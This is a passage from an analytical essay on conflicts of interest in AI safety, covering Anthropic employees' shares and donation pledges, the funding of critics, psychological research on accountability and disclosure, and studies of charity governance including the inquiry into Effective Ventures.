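An example with invented figures shows why paying evaluators in cash may still be better. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. An evaluator on a cash salary warns about 80 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the safe ones. An evaluator with shares warns about 50 percent of the dangerous models and 2 percent of the safe ones. Colleagues who hear a warning should be 80 percent confident that the model is dangerous if it comes from the first evaluator, and 96 percent confident if it comes from the second. But the second evaluator gives no warning about half of the dangerous models, compared with 20 percent for the first, and greater credibility doesn't help in those cases.

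Scholl's proposal also wouldn't change much for the founders, who have the final say on many decisions and already own billions of dollars in shares.

### Two employees' reasons for keeping their shares

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Scholl asked why, given these views, he felt comfortable taking shares.

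Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. An employee with influence over the company could lose a lot of money by choosing safety, especially if the safest choice was for Anthropic to drop out of the race. But he wouldn't casually turn down so much money. He could donate some of it, and he also valued the security, the freedom to choose his later work, and the ability to help his family and perhaps have children. He planned to accept the shares for now and arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. He would give them up if he later decided that he should.

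Carlsmith openly gave weight to his own interests instead of arguing that everything he wanted would serve the mission, which makes his reasoning unusually easy to assess. The weak point is his plan to reconsider, because by the time he does, he may have more to lose, and most of the colleagues he asks for advice will probably own shares too.

Carlsmith was less sure what the rule should be for everyone. If safety staff alone had to take large pay cuts, a researcher who cares about both safety and money might work on making models more capable instead. Paying safety staff the same total amount in cash would avoid this problem.

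Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models, doubted that owning shares biased employees much. Thomas couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Thomas added that someone whose decisions depended on the shares' value would put more effort into reducing their taxes. The people around an employee seemed to Thomas a much larger source of bias. Thomas guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as owning shares does.

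A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders had good reason to be skeptical, and named other likely sources of bias, such as a stable, high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. Thomas still felt sure that the shares accounted for a tiny part of the total bias.

Thomas's introspection is weak evidence, because people who reason toward a conclusion they want generally don't notice it. In the Texas lawsuit experiment, participants who learned about the bias expected to find it only in the other side. But the experiment also partly supports Thomas. Participants were bargaining over only small sums, so being assigned a side was apparently enough to bias them. If the same is true at Anthropic, an employee who received only cash would still lean toward the company, and halving someone's shares might do little to reduce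 their bias. This is a lot to infer from a laboratory experiment whose effect shrank when other researchers repeated it.

Thomas, an insider, has also given an unusually clear account of how Anthropic might go wrong through self-serving reasoning, without any conspiracy. Its leaders could pursue the mission in good faith but hold biased beliefs about what would serve it, or report facts selectively without feeling that they were deceiving anyone.

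### Whether a promise to donate removes the bias

Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity. Thomas says Anthropic matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their shares, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter.

Suppose an early employee has $40 million in shares and pledges half. The employee keeps $20 million, and charities can expect the other $20 million plus a $60 million match, or $80 million in all. If the share price then falls by 10 percent, the employee loses $2 million and the charities lose up to $8 million. Without the pledge, the employee would have lost $4 million and the charities nothing. The pledge halves the employee's loss but raises the combined loss from $4 million to as much as $10 million.

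The $8 million figure assumes that the match rises and falls with the share price. If Anthropic had already put aside $60 million in cash, the charities would lose only $2 million, from the fall in the value of the employee's own gift. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic told prospective investors about a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments. That suggests it pays the match in shares. If so, $8 million is about right.

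Whether the pledge weakens the employee's wish for a high share price depends on how much they care about the charities. Let *w* be how much the employee values a dollar for charity relative to a dollar of their own. Without the pledge, a 10 percent fall feels like losing $4 million. With it, the fall feels like losing $2 million plus *w* times $8 million. The pledge therefore weakens the wish only if *w* is less than 0.25.

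But an employee with such a low *w* has little reason to pledge. Pledging leaves the employee with $20 million instead of $40 million and gives charity $80 million, which is attractive only if *w* is more than 0.25. So, leaving aside taxes and reputation, anyone who pledges out of concern for the charities ends up with more reason than before to want a high share price.

Thomas replied that many colleagues plan to give to similar causes, so those causes will benefit from Anthropic's success whether or not Thomas signs anything. If colleagues' pledges are worth $10 billion to charities, a 10 percent fall in their value costs the charities $1 billion, and one more employee's pledge adds only $8 million to that loss. Thomas estimated that about 99 percent of the charitable incentive already existed. On this view, the pledge is worth making because it reduces the private incentive, but a much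 larger charitable incentive remains.

A charitable incentive isn't necessarily a bias, because an employee deciding whether to delay a model should count the donations that would be lost as well as the danger the delay would prevent. But the value of the shares can be looked up and the danger can't be measured, so an employee can sincerely conclude that a known sum for good causes outweighs a vague risk. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same temptation. One person pointed out to Thomas that being a rich philanthropist is no use if the world ends before the money does any good.

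A later employee with $40 million in shares who pledges a quarter of them, the maximum, would keep $30 million, and charities could expect $20 million. If the share price then fell 10 percent, the employee would lose $3 million and the charities would lose $2 million.

Each founder who gave away 80 percent would keep about $4 billion, and a 10 percent fall in value would cost them about $400 million. Few people could spend $4 billion on themselves, so a wish for luxury is probably a weak motive for a founder, with or without the promise. Pride in the company and the power of running it may be stronger motives, and the promise affects neither. If moral licensing works through reputation, a famous promise could also make colleagues less likely to question the person who made it.

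Selling shares reduces the conflict more reliably than promising to donate them. If a charitable account sells its Anthropic shares and keeps the cash, the charity loses nothing if the price later falls. Staff have had few chances to do this. According to a forum post that relied partly on private information, employees sold about $5 billion in shares in an arranged sale before the company went public, but under the rules their charitable accounts could sell only $250 million.

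### Signs that Anthropic would accept a loss

Anthropic's leaders seem to take the problem seriously. In his August article, Fore cites an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted answering that they wouldn't be happy. Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money will make it harder to keep employees who care about the mission.

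The question may discourage people who mainly want to get rich. But candidates can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching. Candidates can also more easily accept the idea of losing shares when they don't yet own any.

Stronger evidence came 11 days after the offering. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing to mean that it wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

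The delay probably won't reduce the danger by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But six weeks matter in a race with OpenAI and Google, so the decision is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some commercial advantage for safety. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if safety required a sacrifice that could ruin the company. Before joining, Carlsmith was wary of any argument for Anthropic that depended on the company accepting losses that large.

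### When employees pay for their employer's critics

Some of Anthropic's new wealth will probably go to AI safety groups, including ones that test its models or campaign against its plans. According to one estimate on the forum, people sympathetic to effective altruism hold Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion, or more. If they had $20 billion and gave 5 percent of it to AI safety each year, that would be $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving was expected to spend on the field in 2026.

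Some people in the movement fear that this money will lead groups that should be watching Anthropic to serve its interests instead. This could happen without anyone planning it. The commenter on jenn's post worried that charities would be afraid to offend such donors, and a group that only hopes for a grant has the same reason to be careful.

The field could also become friendlier to Anthropic without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten groups are friendly to Anthropic and ten are hostile, and each has ten staff. Donors who work at Anthropic will often find the friendly groups more sensible, because they share those groups' views. If their donations let the friendly groups double in size, the share of the field's staff who work for friendly groups will rise from half to two-thirds.

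Critics who take this money may also lose funding if they succeed. Suppose a group spends $5 million a year and gets 60 percent of it from people who donate Anthropic shares. If the group wins a regulation that halves the share price, those donors' gifts might halve too, and the group would lose $1.5 million a year.

Researchers could test these fears. One forum member thought the signs would include going easy on Anthropic, being especially hard on OpenAI, and proposing policies that happen to favor Anthropic. A researcher could compare a group's responses when both companies do much the same thing, such as weakening a safety policy. Gentler treatment of Anthropic wouldn't prove capture, though, because Anthropic might have given better reasons or have a better record.

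Comparing groups that take the money with groups that don't would help show whether donations soften criticism of Anthropic. Suppose groups of both kinds each published ten criticisms of Anthropic a year before the donations began. Afterwards, the groups without the money publish nine and the groups with it publish six. An improvement in Anthropic's conduct could explain the shared drop of one, but not the further drop of three. If the funded groups had been gentler from the start, it would be more likely that donors chose groups they already agreed with, although groups hoping for money may also have softened early. Researchers would need to know who funds whom, which is difficult when donors give anonymously. Most of the money hasn't arrived yet, so they can still record what groups say beforehand.

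Anthropic's staff don't all agree with their employer, and some might fund work it dislikes, which could help prevent capture. Some signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Carlsmith hadn't signed it when a reader asked, because he was unsure about requiring public support, but he favored the right kind of global ban. Thomas has said that more outside criticism of Anthropic would be welcome, especially if it identified particular biases and neglected problems.

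Coefficient Giving, the largest of the other funders that groups can turn to, also has ties to Anthropic. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, who has also invested in Anthropic. One forum member thought friendships between the two organizations' leaders were an even greater conflict of interest than the investment, but described this argument as speculation. Thomas similarly thinks the people around an employee matter more than the employee's shares.

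Coefficient Giving has sometimes been open about such ties. Its 2017 write-up of the OpenAI grant disclosed Karnofsky's engagement. When Karnofsky later left, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer did much grantmaking and that the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage.

Karnofsky's departure resolved the conflict of interest for the foundation but not for him, because he was leaving to work on AI policy. One reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and found it more alarming for him to influence national policy than to influence grants.

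Evaluators have similar trouble deciding which money to refuse. A group such as METR could decline all payments from AI companies, but that rule wouldn't cover a gift from an engineer who works at one, or from a fund that manages the engineer's donations. If it refused those gifts too, it would lose money from some of the people who best understand why its work matters.

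## Which kinds of accountability make judgment fairer

Charities and companies can't remove every conflict of interest, so they often ask insiders to explain their decisions. Psychologists call this accountability, and Aleksovska et al. (2019) counted 266 experiments on it published up to 2016. Accountability helps only under certain conditions, which many boards and funders don't meet.

### Explaining a decision to someone else

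Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached it to an audience whose views they don't know. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most other forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He added that, for accountability to help, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

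Choosing an office illustrates the reasons for these conditions. A director who knows whether the board prefers a comfortable office or a cheap one can recommend that kind without much thought. A director who doesn't know has to prepare for objections from both sides. But if the director has already signed the lease, the board's questions will mostly prompt them to look for ways to justify it.

Experienced professionals also tell audiences what they want to hear. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, had advertising agency staff discuss an advertisement in a simulated meeting. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasize whatever the people they answered to would accept. An AI safety director who has spent ten years in the movement can usually guess what its main funder thinks, so having to report to that funder may not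 make the director more self-critical.

Most of this research measures accuracy, not whether people favor themselves. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* summarizes an exception by Pitesa and Thau, in which participants made simulated investments for someone else. They could choose risky investments that would probably earn themselves money but lose money for the other person. Participants became less self-serving when they expected to explain how they had decided, but more self-serving when they expected to explain the result they were aiming for.

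*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between people who had to answer for their results and people who had to answer for their methods. Accountability for results worked better on complex tasks, and accountability for methods worked better on simple ones. Buying an office is complex, but these findings are at most weak evidence for judging a director by results. The tasks, such as forecasting events, tested skill rather than fairness, and the findings varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity. An AI safety charity also has trouble measuring its results, so its board may have little choice but to ask about methods.

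Recent experiments give reason to doubt that explaining one's methods does much to reduce self-interested bias. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, had 967 people copy out tongue twisters, then told them they had made nearly twice as many mistakes as another participant. A third person, the "decider," divided a £1 penalty between the two. In one group, the decider unfairly took 25p from the participant and 75p from the other person. In another group, the decider fairly did the reverse. Participants rated the unfair decider who favored them as slightly more moral than the fair one who didn't (4.33 compared with 4.13 on a seven-point scale). Knowing in advance that they would have to justify their ratings made no significant difference.

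Two further experiments, in which participants expected a recorded interview about their reasons, also found no benefit. This is discouraging because participants knew about the interview before they made their judgments and had little idea what the interviewer thought. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the extra thought to prepare justifications. However, the participants were anonymous and online, and may not have cared about the interviewer's opinion. In the first experiment, even participants who weren't told about an interview expected to some extent to explain themselves, so the two groups differed less than the researchers intended.

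The people in these experiments resemble a charity's staff more than its director. They were judging someone whose decision had benefited them, as staff do when they judge a director who moved them to a better office. The staff's approval is therefore weak evidence that the director decided well.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Insiders can also disclose that they stand to gain and leave others to take that into account. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that conflict-of-interest policies differ widely but nearly all rely on disclosure.

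Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group estimators were told this in a note under the advice.

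The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the average results:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

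Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators trusted them less, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration. Compared with the group that had no conflict, suggestions were $7.68 higher and estimates were $3.93 higher in the group where the conflict was disclosed, so estimators corrected for only about half of the exaggeration.

Students in that experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated what four houses had sold for. The true average was about $190,000. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one, and $255,000 when they disclosed it. Estimators who knew about the conflict earned over a third less than those who didn't. About half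 of the exaggeration again ended up in the estimates, even though each pair worked together for four rounds and learned some of the true prices along the way.

Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel free to do so because they have given fair warning, a form of moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both in later experiments. The first explanation seems safer because licensing has held up poorly in other research, and it could explain the coin and house results on its own.

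Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This matters for charities, where an insider's bias is usually sincere. Cain helped start this dispute and has a reputation at stake in it, but has also named people whom disclosure should help, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, who know how much to discount what they hear. A grantmaker who has read hundreds of budgets might know this too, but a new board member probably doesn't.

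In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect and who helped clients estimate the value of coins in a jar. They concluded that requiring advisers to disclose conflicts of interest can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Charities compete for grants, but this competition may be a weaker check on them, because a funder may never learn what an office did for research, whereas the coins in a jar can eventually be counted.

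When a director proposes an office, the board already knows who will work there, so a formal declaration of interest tells it little. Cain suggests that disclosure can even pressure listeners to do what the adviser wants. A board member who has just heard how much the director would enjoy the office may find it awkward to refuse. A declaration is more useful when the interest is hidden, such as a director's share in the building, because the board can then exclude the director from the decision.

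### Judging the options before knowing which one pays

Advisers in the coin and house experiments knew from the start which answer would pay them. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested whether delaying that knowledge helps. Their advisers recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60 percent chance of paying $2. Product B's chance was either 80 or 40 percent, and the advisers didn't know which.

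As a clue, each adviser saw one random draw from product B. If the draw paid out, B's estimated chance rose to about 67 percent, which made it the better choice. If it didn't, B's chance fell to 50 percent and A was better. Advisers also received 15 cents for recommending a particular product, whether or not it was the better one.

When the payment and the clue favored different products, 79 percent of advisers who learned about the payment first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the clue first. Both groups had the same information by the time they decided, so the difference came from the order in which they received it. Advisers who saw the payment and the clue on the same screen behaved like those who learned about the payment first. A board memo that describes a building's merits and the staff's enthusiasm for it on the same page may therefore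 present the merits too late to prevent bias.

In the main experiment, advisers could say whether they preferred to see the payment or the clue first. When choosing cost them a third of their commission, 41 percent still chose to see the payment first, and 30 percent chose to see the clue first. Those who wanted to see the payment first had also tended to make more selfish choices in a separate task. But when the researchers showed some of them the clue first, they made fewer self-serving recommendations than those who saw the payment first as they wanted. A fixed rule can therefore help people who would not have chosen it, and letting each director choose the order would miss the people who need the rule most.

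The result fits the Texas lawsuit experiment, in which people who read the evidence before learning their side showed less bias. Raising the commission a hundredfold, to $15, didn't significantly change the effect, though $15 is far less than a founder's shares could be worth. Seeing the clue first reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, since most advisers who did so still recommended the product they were paid to recommend.

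### Warnings and arguments for the other side

Warning people about bias has a poor record, although it would be easier than holding them accountable. Cain's dissertation describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The suggestions influenced the answers, and the warnings had no detectable effect.

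*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* argues that warnings can help people adjust a starting number they came up with themselves, but not one that someone else gave them. A seller's asking price and a director's guess about productivity are both numbers that someone else gives the board.

Explaining a specific bias may work better than a general warning, but the evidence is inconsistent. Lu and colleagues taught some participants how self-interest distorts moral judgments and told them to judge by fairness. This removed the bias in an experiment with nearly 700 people, but not in a later one with 641. The results may differ because the first experiment compared an unfair act with a fair one, while the second included only wrongful acts.

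Asking people to find fault with their own case is more promising. In a later version of the Texas lawsuit experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff explained the bias to participants and had them list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of pairs who didn't do this. Writing an essay in favor of the opponent didn't help, perhaps because people can argue for the other side without doubting their own. The benefit of listing weaknesses may be smaller than it looks, since the bias was smaller when other researchers repeated the original experiment.

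### A procedure for buying an office

Suppose the director in the earlier office example, whose 20 staff cost $4 million a year, wants to buy a building instead of renting an office for $300,000 a year. Nobody has tested a complete procedure for this decision, but the experiments suggest parts of one, and the rest is inference.

1. Before anyone visits a building, the board writes down what the office must provide and what would make it refuse. It might require 25 desks and two meeting rooms, and agree to refuse any building whose extra cost exceeds an independent estimate of its benefits. The experiments on order support setting standards first. But the director already knows that a pleasant office would be pleasant, so it is an inference that the same method works here.
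2. The board tells the director at the start that they will have to explain their methods to an outside reviewer, whom it will choose later. The director then can't tailor the case to the reviewer's views. Lerner and Tetlock's review supports this, though the experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that it won't be enough.
3. Someone who won't use the office and doesn't work for the director estimates its benefits, before hearing the director's guess or the asking price. Advisers without a conflict gave advice close to their private estimates in the coin experiment, and the research on suggested answers supports hiding the figures. It is an inference that an outsider can judge productivity well. They should ask the staff for facts, such as how often noise interrupts a meeting, and make the estimate themselves.
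4. The director lists the weaknesses in the case for buying. This rests on the lawsuit experiment, where it helped two opponents to agree. A director and a friendly board may agree too easily already, so the list should go to the outside reviewer as well.
5. The board compares the purchase with the best other use of the money. This step rests on arithmetic rather than psychology.
6. The board sets a date for review and the conditions under which it would sell. No experiment described here tests this, but people tend to defend what they have already chosen, so someone who didn't approve the purchase should carry out the review. The grant for Wytham Abbey included a condition for selling, and the charity did eventually sell.

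A committee of staff is a poor substitute for the independent estimate, because its members would all use the office. Cain also cites research in which groups treated outsiders more selfishly than individuals did.

Suppose the building costs $5 million to buy and $150,000 a year to run. If the charity could earn 5 percent on that money elsewhere, owning the building costs $400,000 a year, or $100,000 more than renting. That $100,000 would pay for half a researcher, which is 2.5 percent more staff. If the independent estimate is that the building would make the staff 3 percent more productive, the gain is worth $120,000 a year and the purchase looks worthwhile.

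But the charity might lose its funding and have to sell after three years. If it sold for 20 percent less than it paid, it would lose $1 million, or about $333,000 for each year it owned the building. A 6 percent chance of this adds $20,000 a year to the expected cost, which cancels the advantage of buying. If the board thinks an early sale is more likely than that, it should refuse under its own rule. With the director's more hopeful guess of 5 percent, the gain would be worth $200,000 a year and the board could accept a 30 percent chance of an early sale. The decision may therefore depend on whose estimate the board uses, so it should settle that before anyone has seen the building.

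All this might take 60 hours, or $6,000 at $100 an hour. That is little to spend on a $5 million decision but far too much for a piece of furniture. For small purchases, it is enough for someone who won't use the item to ask whether a cheaper one would do.

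## What boards, regulators and funders can do

A careful procedure for buying an office doesn't help if the board can skip it unnoticed, so charities also rely on standing checks such as audits, independent directors and regulators. Researchers have used tax filings to study which of these are associated with fewer problems.

### What studies of charities have found

Since 2008, US charities have had to disclose any significant "asset diversion" (theft or other unauthorized use of their assets) that they discover. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) compared 764 of these disclosures with the same number of tax returns from charities that had disclosed none, matched by field, year and approximate size. In the 319 cases where the charity gave a figure, the average loss was $1.5 million.

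The charities with diversions had weaker controls on ten of the eleven measures. For example, 52 percent had an independent audit, compared with 67 percent of the others, and 66 percent had a conflict-of-interest policy, compared with 76 percent. When Harris and colleagues considered all eleven measures together, audits and conflict-of-interest policies were still associated with fewer diversions. So were having the board read the tax return before filing it, keeping management in-house, and getting money from bondholders, governments or donors who restrict its use. Whistleblower policies and the share of independent directors were no longer significantly associated with diversions.

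The strongest links were with public debt and government grants. Harris and colleagues report that each was associated with a 38 percent lower likelihood of a diversion, but they seem to have read these percentages directly from logistic regression coefficients. The usual conversion gives odds about 31 percent lower. The result for government grants is also fragile. Charities with diversions were more likely to have such grants (46 percent compared with 33 percent), and the link changed direction only after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The main one was complexity, which they measured by counting a charity's types of income, including government grants.

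Charities with good rules may have fewer scandals for reasons other than the rules. A careful founder is likely to hire both an auditor and honest staff, so audited charities would have fewer thefts even if the auditors never caught anyone. Better controls also uncover a larger share of thefts. Suppose 1,000 charities with weak controls suffer 40 thefts and discover a quarter of them, while 1,000 with strong controls suffer 20 and discover three-quarters. The second group has half as many thefts but reports 15, compared with 10 for the first. Harris and colleagues point out that better detection would hide some of the benefit of controls, so the true benefit could be larger than they found, but they don't claim that the controls prevented the diversions.

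Few of the disputes about AI safety organizations involve theft, and other studies measure outcomes only slightly closer to insider spending. *"Corporate governance" and performance in nonprofit organizations* (2022) reports that, across 6,853 charities, independent boards, oversight of the chief executive and transparency were associated with spending more of donors' money on the mission. But a research charity can record a trip to a beach resort as spending on its mission, so this measure could miss it. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman's *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* (2015) found that six of seven measures of good governance were associated with higher donations in a sample of 10,846 organizations. Donors may reward good governance, but a charity that raises more money can also afford better governance.

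A law that applies in only one place gives better evidence of a rule's effects than voluntary policies do, because the charities there didn't choose it. In July 2014, New York began barring nonprofit executives from the room while their boards discuss or vote on their pay. Babenko, Bennett and Sen (2026), in *Regulating CEO Pay*, studied 14,111 nonprofits and found that the law reduced chief executives' pay by 2 percent. The executives didn't work less, and their organizations' performance improved.

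An earlier draft, Babenko, Bennett and Sen's *Regulating CEO Pay* (2021), reports that CEOs' salaries fell by 1.7 percent and their bonuses by 4.8 percent. This makes sense if CEOs had the most influence over the parts of their pay that boards could set freely. The largest fall, 8.8 percent, was in what the draft calls perquisites, though these include severance pay and some retirement earnings. Pay didn't fall for other executives, whom the law hardly affected.

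The effect is small. A 2 percent cut to pay of $300,000 a year is only $6,000, and the effect was weaker at charities than at more commercial nonprofits. But some boards probably sent their executives out of the room before the law required it, so the effect may have been larger at the boards that had not.

*Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2006) compared US states using data on more than 9,000 charities from 1987 to 2000. Laws that help officials detect misuse were associated with lower pay for insiders and more charitable spending. Laws that give officials more power to prosecute were associated only with lower pay at private foundations, and that link was less certain. States with strict detection laws may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that insiders respond more to the chance of being noticed than to the severity of the punishment.

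### What each arrangement can check

Oversight arrangements differ in which private benefits they can limit and in how they fail. An audit, for example, can reveal that a director charged a holiday to the charity, but not that the board gave a grant to a friend's weak project.

| Arrangement | What it checks best | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Pay and control | Time, information and the power to refuse | They are the director's friends, or learn everything from the director |
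| Recusal | Pay, and grants to friends | Someone else who can decide | Colleagues do what the absent person wants |
| Outside pay review | Pay | A reviewer whom the executive didn't choose | The reviewer compares the job with better-paid ones |
| Published accounts | Pay and large deals | Readers who look and can compare | Shared comforts vanish into large totals |
| Audit | Theft and unrecorded perks | Complete records | The board approved the waste |
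| Regulator | Improper pay and deals | A reason to investigate, and enough staff | It arrives late and leaves poor judgment alone |
| Whistleblower channel | Private perks and abuses of control | Protection, and someone independent to receive reports | Staff share the benefit or fear for their careers |
| Funder's conditions | Spending | A believable threat to stop paying | The funder is a friend, or the group no longer needs the money |

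A board can meet the IRS definition of independence and still consist of the director's friends. The IRS counts board members as independent if they aren't on the payroll, earn no more than $10,000 from the charity as contractors, and have no part, personally or through family, in a deal that the charity must disclose. The finding by Harris and colleagues that independent board members made no significant difference is therefore weak evidence about board members who also have no personal ties to the director.

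In a 2005 survey, 71 percent of nonprofits didn't require board members to disclose their financial interests in firms that did business with the organization, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Insider deals and other controversial board practices persist, study finds*. Conflict-of-interest policies have since become standard. Between 2009 and 2017, 94 percent of the mostly large nonprofits in the draft by Babenko and colleagues had one.

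Recusal means leaving a decision to others because of a conflict of interest. It has the best evidence of any arrangement here, from the New York law. It suits decisions about pay, because one person gains much more than anyone else. It helps less with decisions about a comfortable office, because any employee who replaced the director in the discussion would also work there.

An outside pay review may add less than the executive's absence. After the New York law, boards also became more likely to use pay consultants, committees and comparisons with other nonprofits. But when Babenko and colleagues adjusted for the new comparisons and reviews, the estimated pay cut only fell from 1.8 to 1.7 percent, so the executive's absence probably mattered more. A 2004 California law instead required "just and reasonable" pay, and two studies that Babenko and colleagues cite found that it led to higher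 pay. One guess is that boards looked for comparisons to defend their executives' salaries and found that others paid more.

Publishing salaries helps only if someone reads them. *When newspapers close, nonprofit executive salaries go up* (Manne, 2024) describes research suggesting that the threat of bad press keeps pay down. Readers also differ in how much they can learn from accounts. Donors usually distrust the figures of charities that report spending nothing on fundraising. *Related parties, financial reporting quality, and donations* (Balsam, Harris and Wong, 2025) reports that donors were less suspicious if such a charity disclosed that a related organization did its fundraising, but only at charities with sophisticated donors.

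Donors also need to know what people in comparable jobs earn. In an experiment in *The Effects of Nonprofit Pay and Market Pay Transparency on Donor Trust*, donors with little information about market pay trusted high-paid and low-paid managers equally, even though the high-paid managers were more likely to give themselves money meant for the mission. When a larger charity hosts an AI safety project, donors may see the project's spending only as part of the host's totals.

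An auditor checks whether the records are accurate and may examine the charity's financial controls. If the board properly approved a $2,000 coffee table and the bookkeeper recorded it, the auditor has no reason to object.

Whistleblowers can report things that never appear in the accounts. Harris and colleagues cite a survey by fraud examiners that found tips were the most common way of detecting fraud. But employees have little reason to report comforts they share. They are more likely to object to an executive's private perk or a grant to a friend, and they need a way to report it that bypasses the executive. In AI safety, their next job or grant may depend on people who know the executive well.

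Most of these arrangements have little effect on who controls an AI company. To influence that, outsiders depend on special arrangements, such as California's agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The inquiry into Effective Ventures

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Eight days later, the UK charity Effective Ventures reported itself to the Charity Commission. The charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund. The remaining trustees told the Commission they had excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on December 19.

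*Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Charity Commission's final report, covers whether the charity's assets were at risk, whether the trustees were protecting them, and how the trustees ran the charity, including their relationships with funders and how they handled conflicts of interest. The inquiry also considered a safeguarding incident that involved a former trustee before that person joined the board. The charity reported the incident in February 2023.

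The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed. They set the FTX money aside, took independent legal advice, and returned about $4.2 million under a settlement. The Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

It did find weak controls. People couldn't always tell whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognize them. New trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The charity also had financial policies that it didn't follow or regularly review as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

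During the inquiry, the two trustees resigned. The charity strengthened its finance and legal teams and its conflict-of-interest policies. It also revised its safeguarding procedures, on which the Commission gave it formal advice. The inquiry closed on May 22, 2024, after 17 months, and the Charity Commission (2024) reported no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees.

This finding counts in the charity's favour, but only to a limited extent. A charity that doesn't ask trustees about their interests will have few records of conflicts, so finding no evidence of a mishandled one means less than it would elsewhere. But the Commission did use its legal powers several times to get documents from the trustees and from third parties. It also doesn't clear every charity it investigates. Civil Society's *Captain Tom’s family ‘repeatedly benefitted’ from ‘mismanaged’ charity, inquiry finds* (2024)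 describes a three-year inquiry in which the Commission found repeated misconduct or mismanagement at another charity, and repeated benefits to the family of the man the charity was named after.

The inquiry began after a funder collapsed and the charity itself submitted a report. A regulator may never have a reason to investigate a charity whose insiders only spend a little too much on their own comfort. The Commission's report doesn't mention Wytham Abbey, which the charity had bought eight months before the inquiry opened. The Commission expects trustees to manage conflicts of interest, inform themselves and make decisions "within the range" that a reasonable board could make, but buying a manor house can fall within that range and still waste money.

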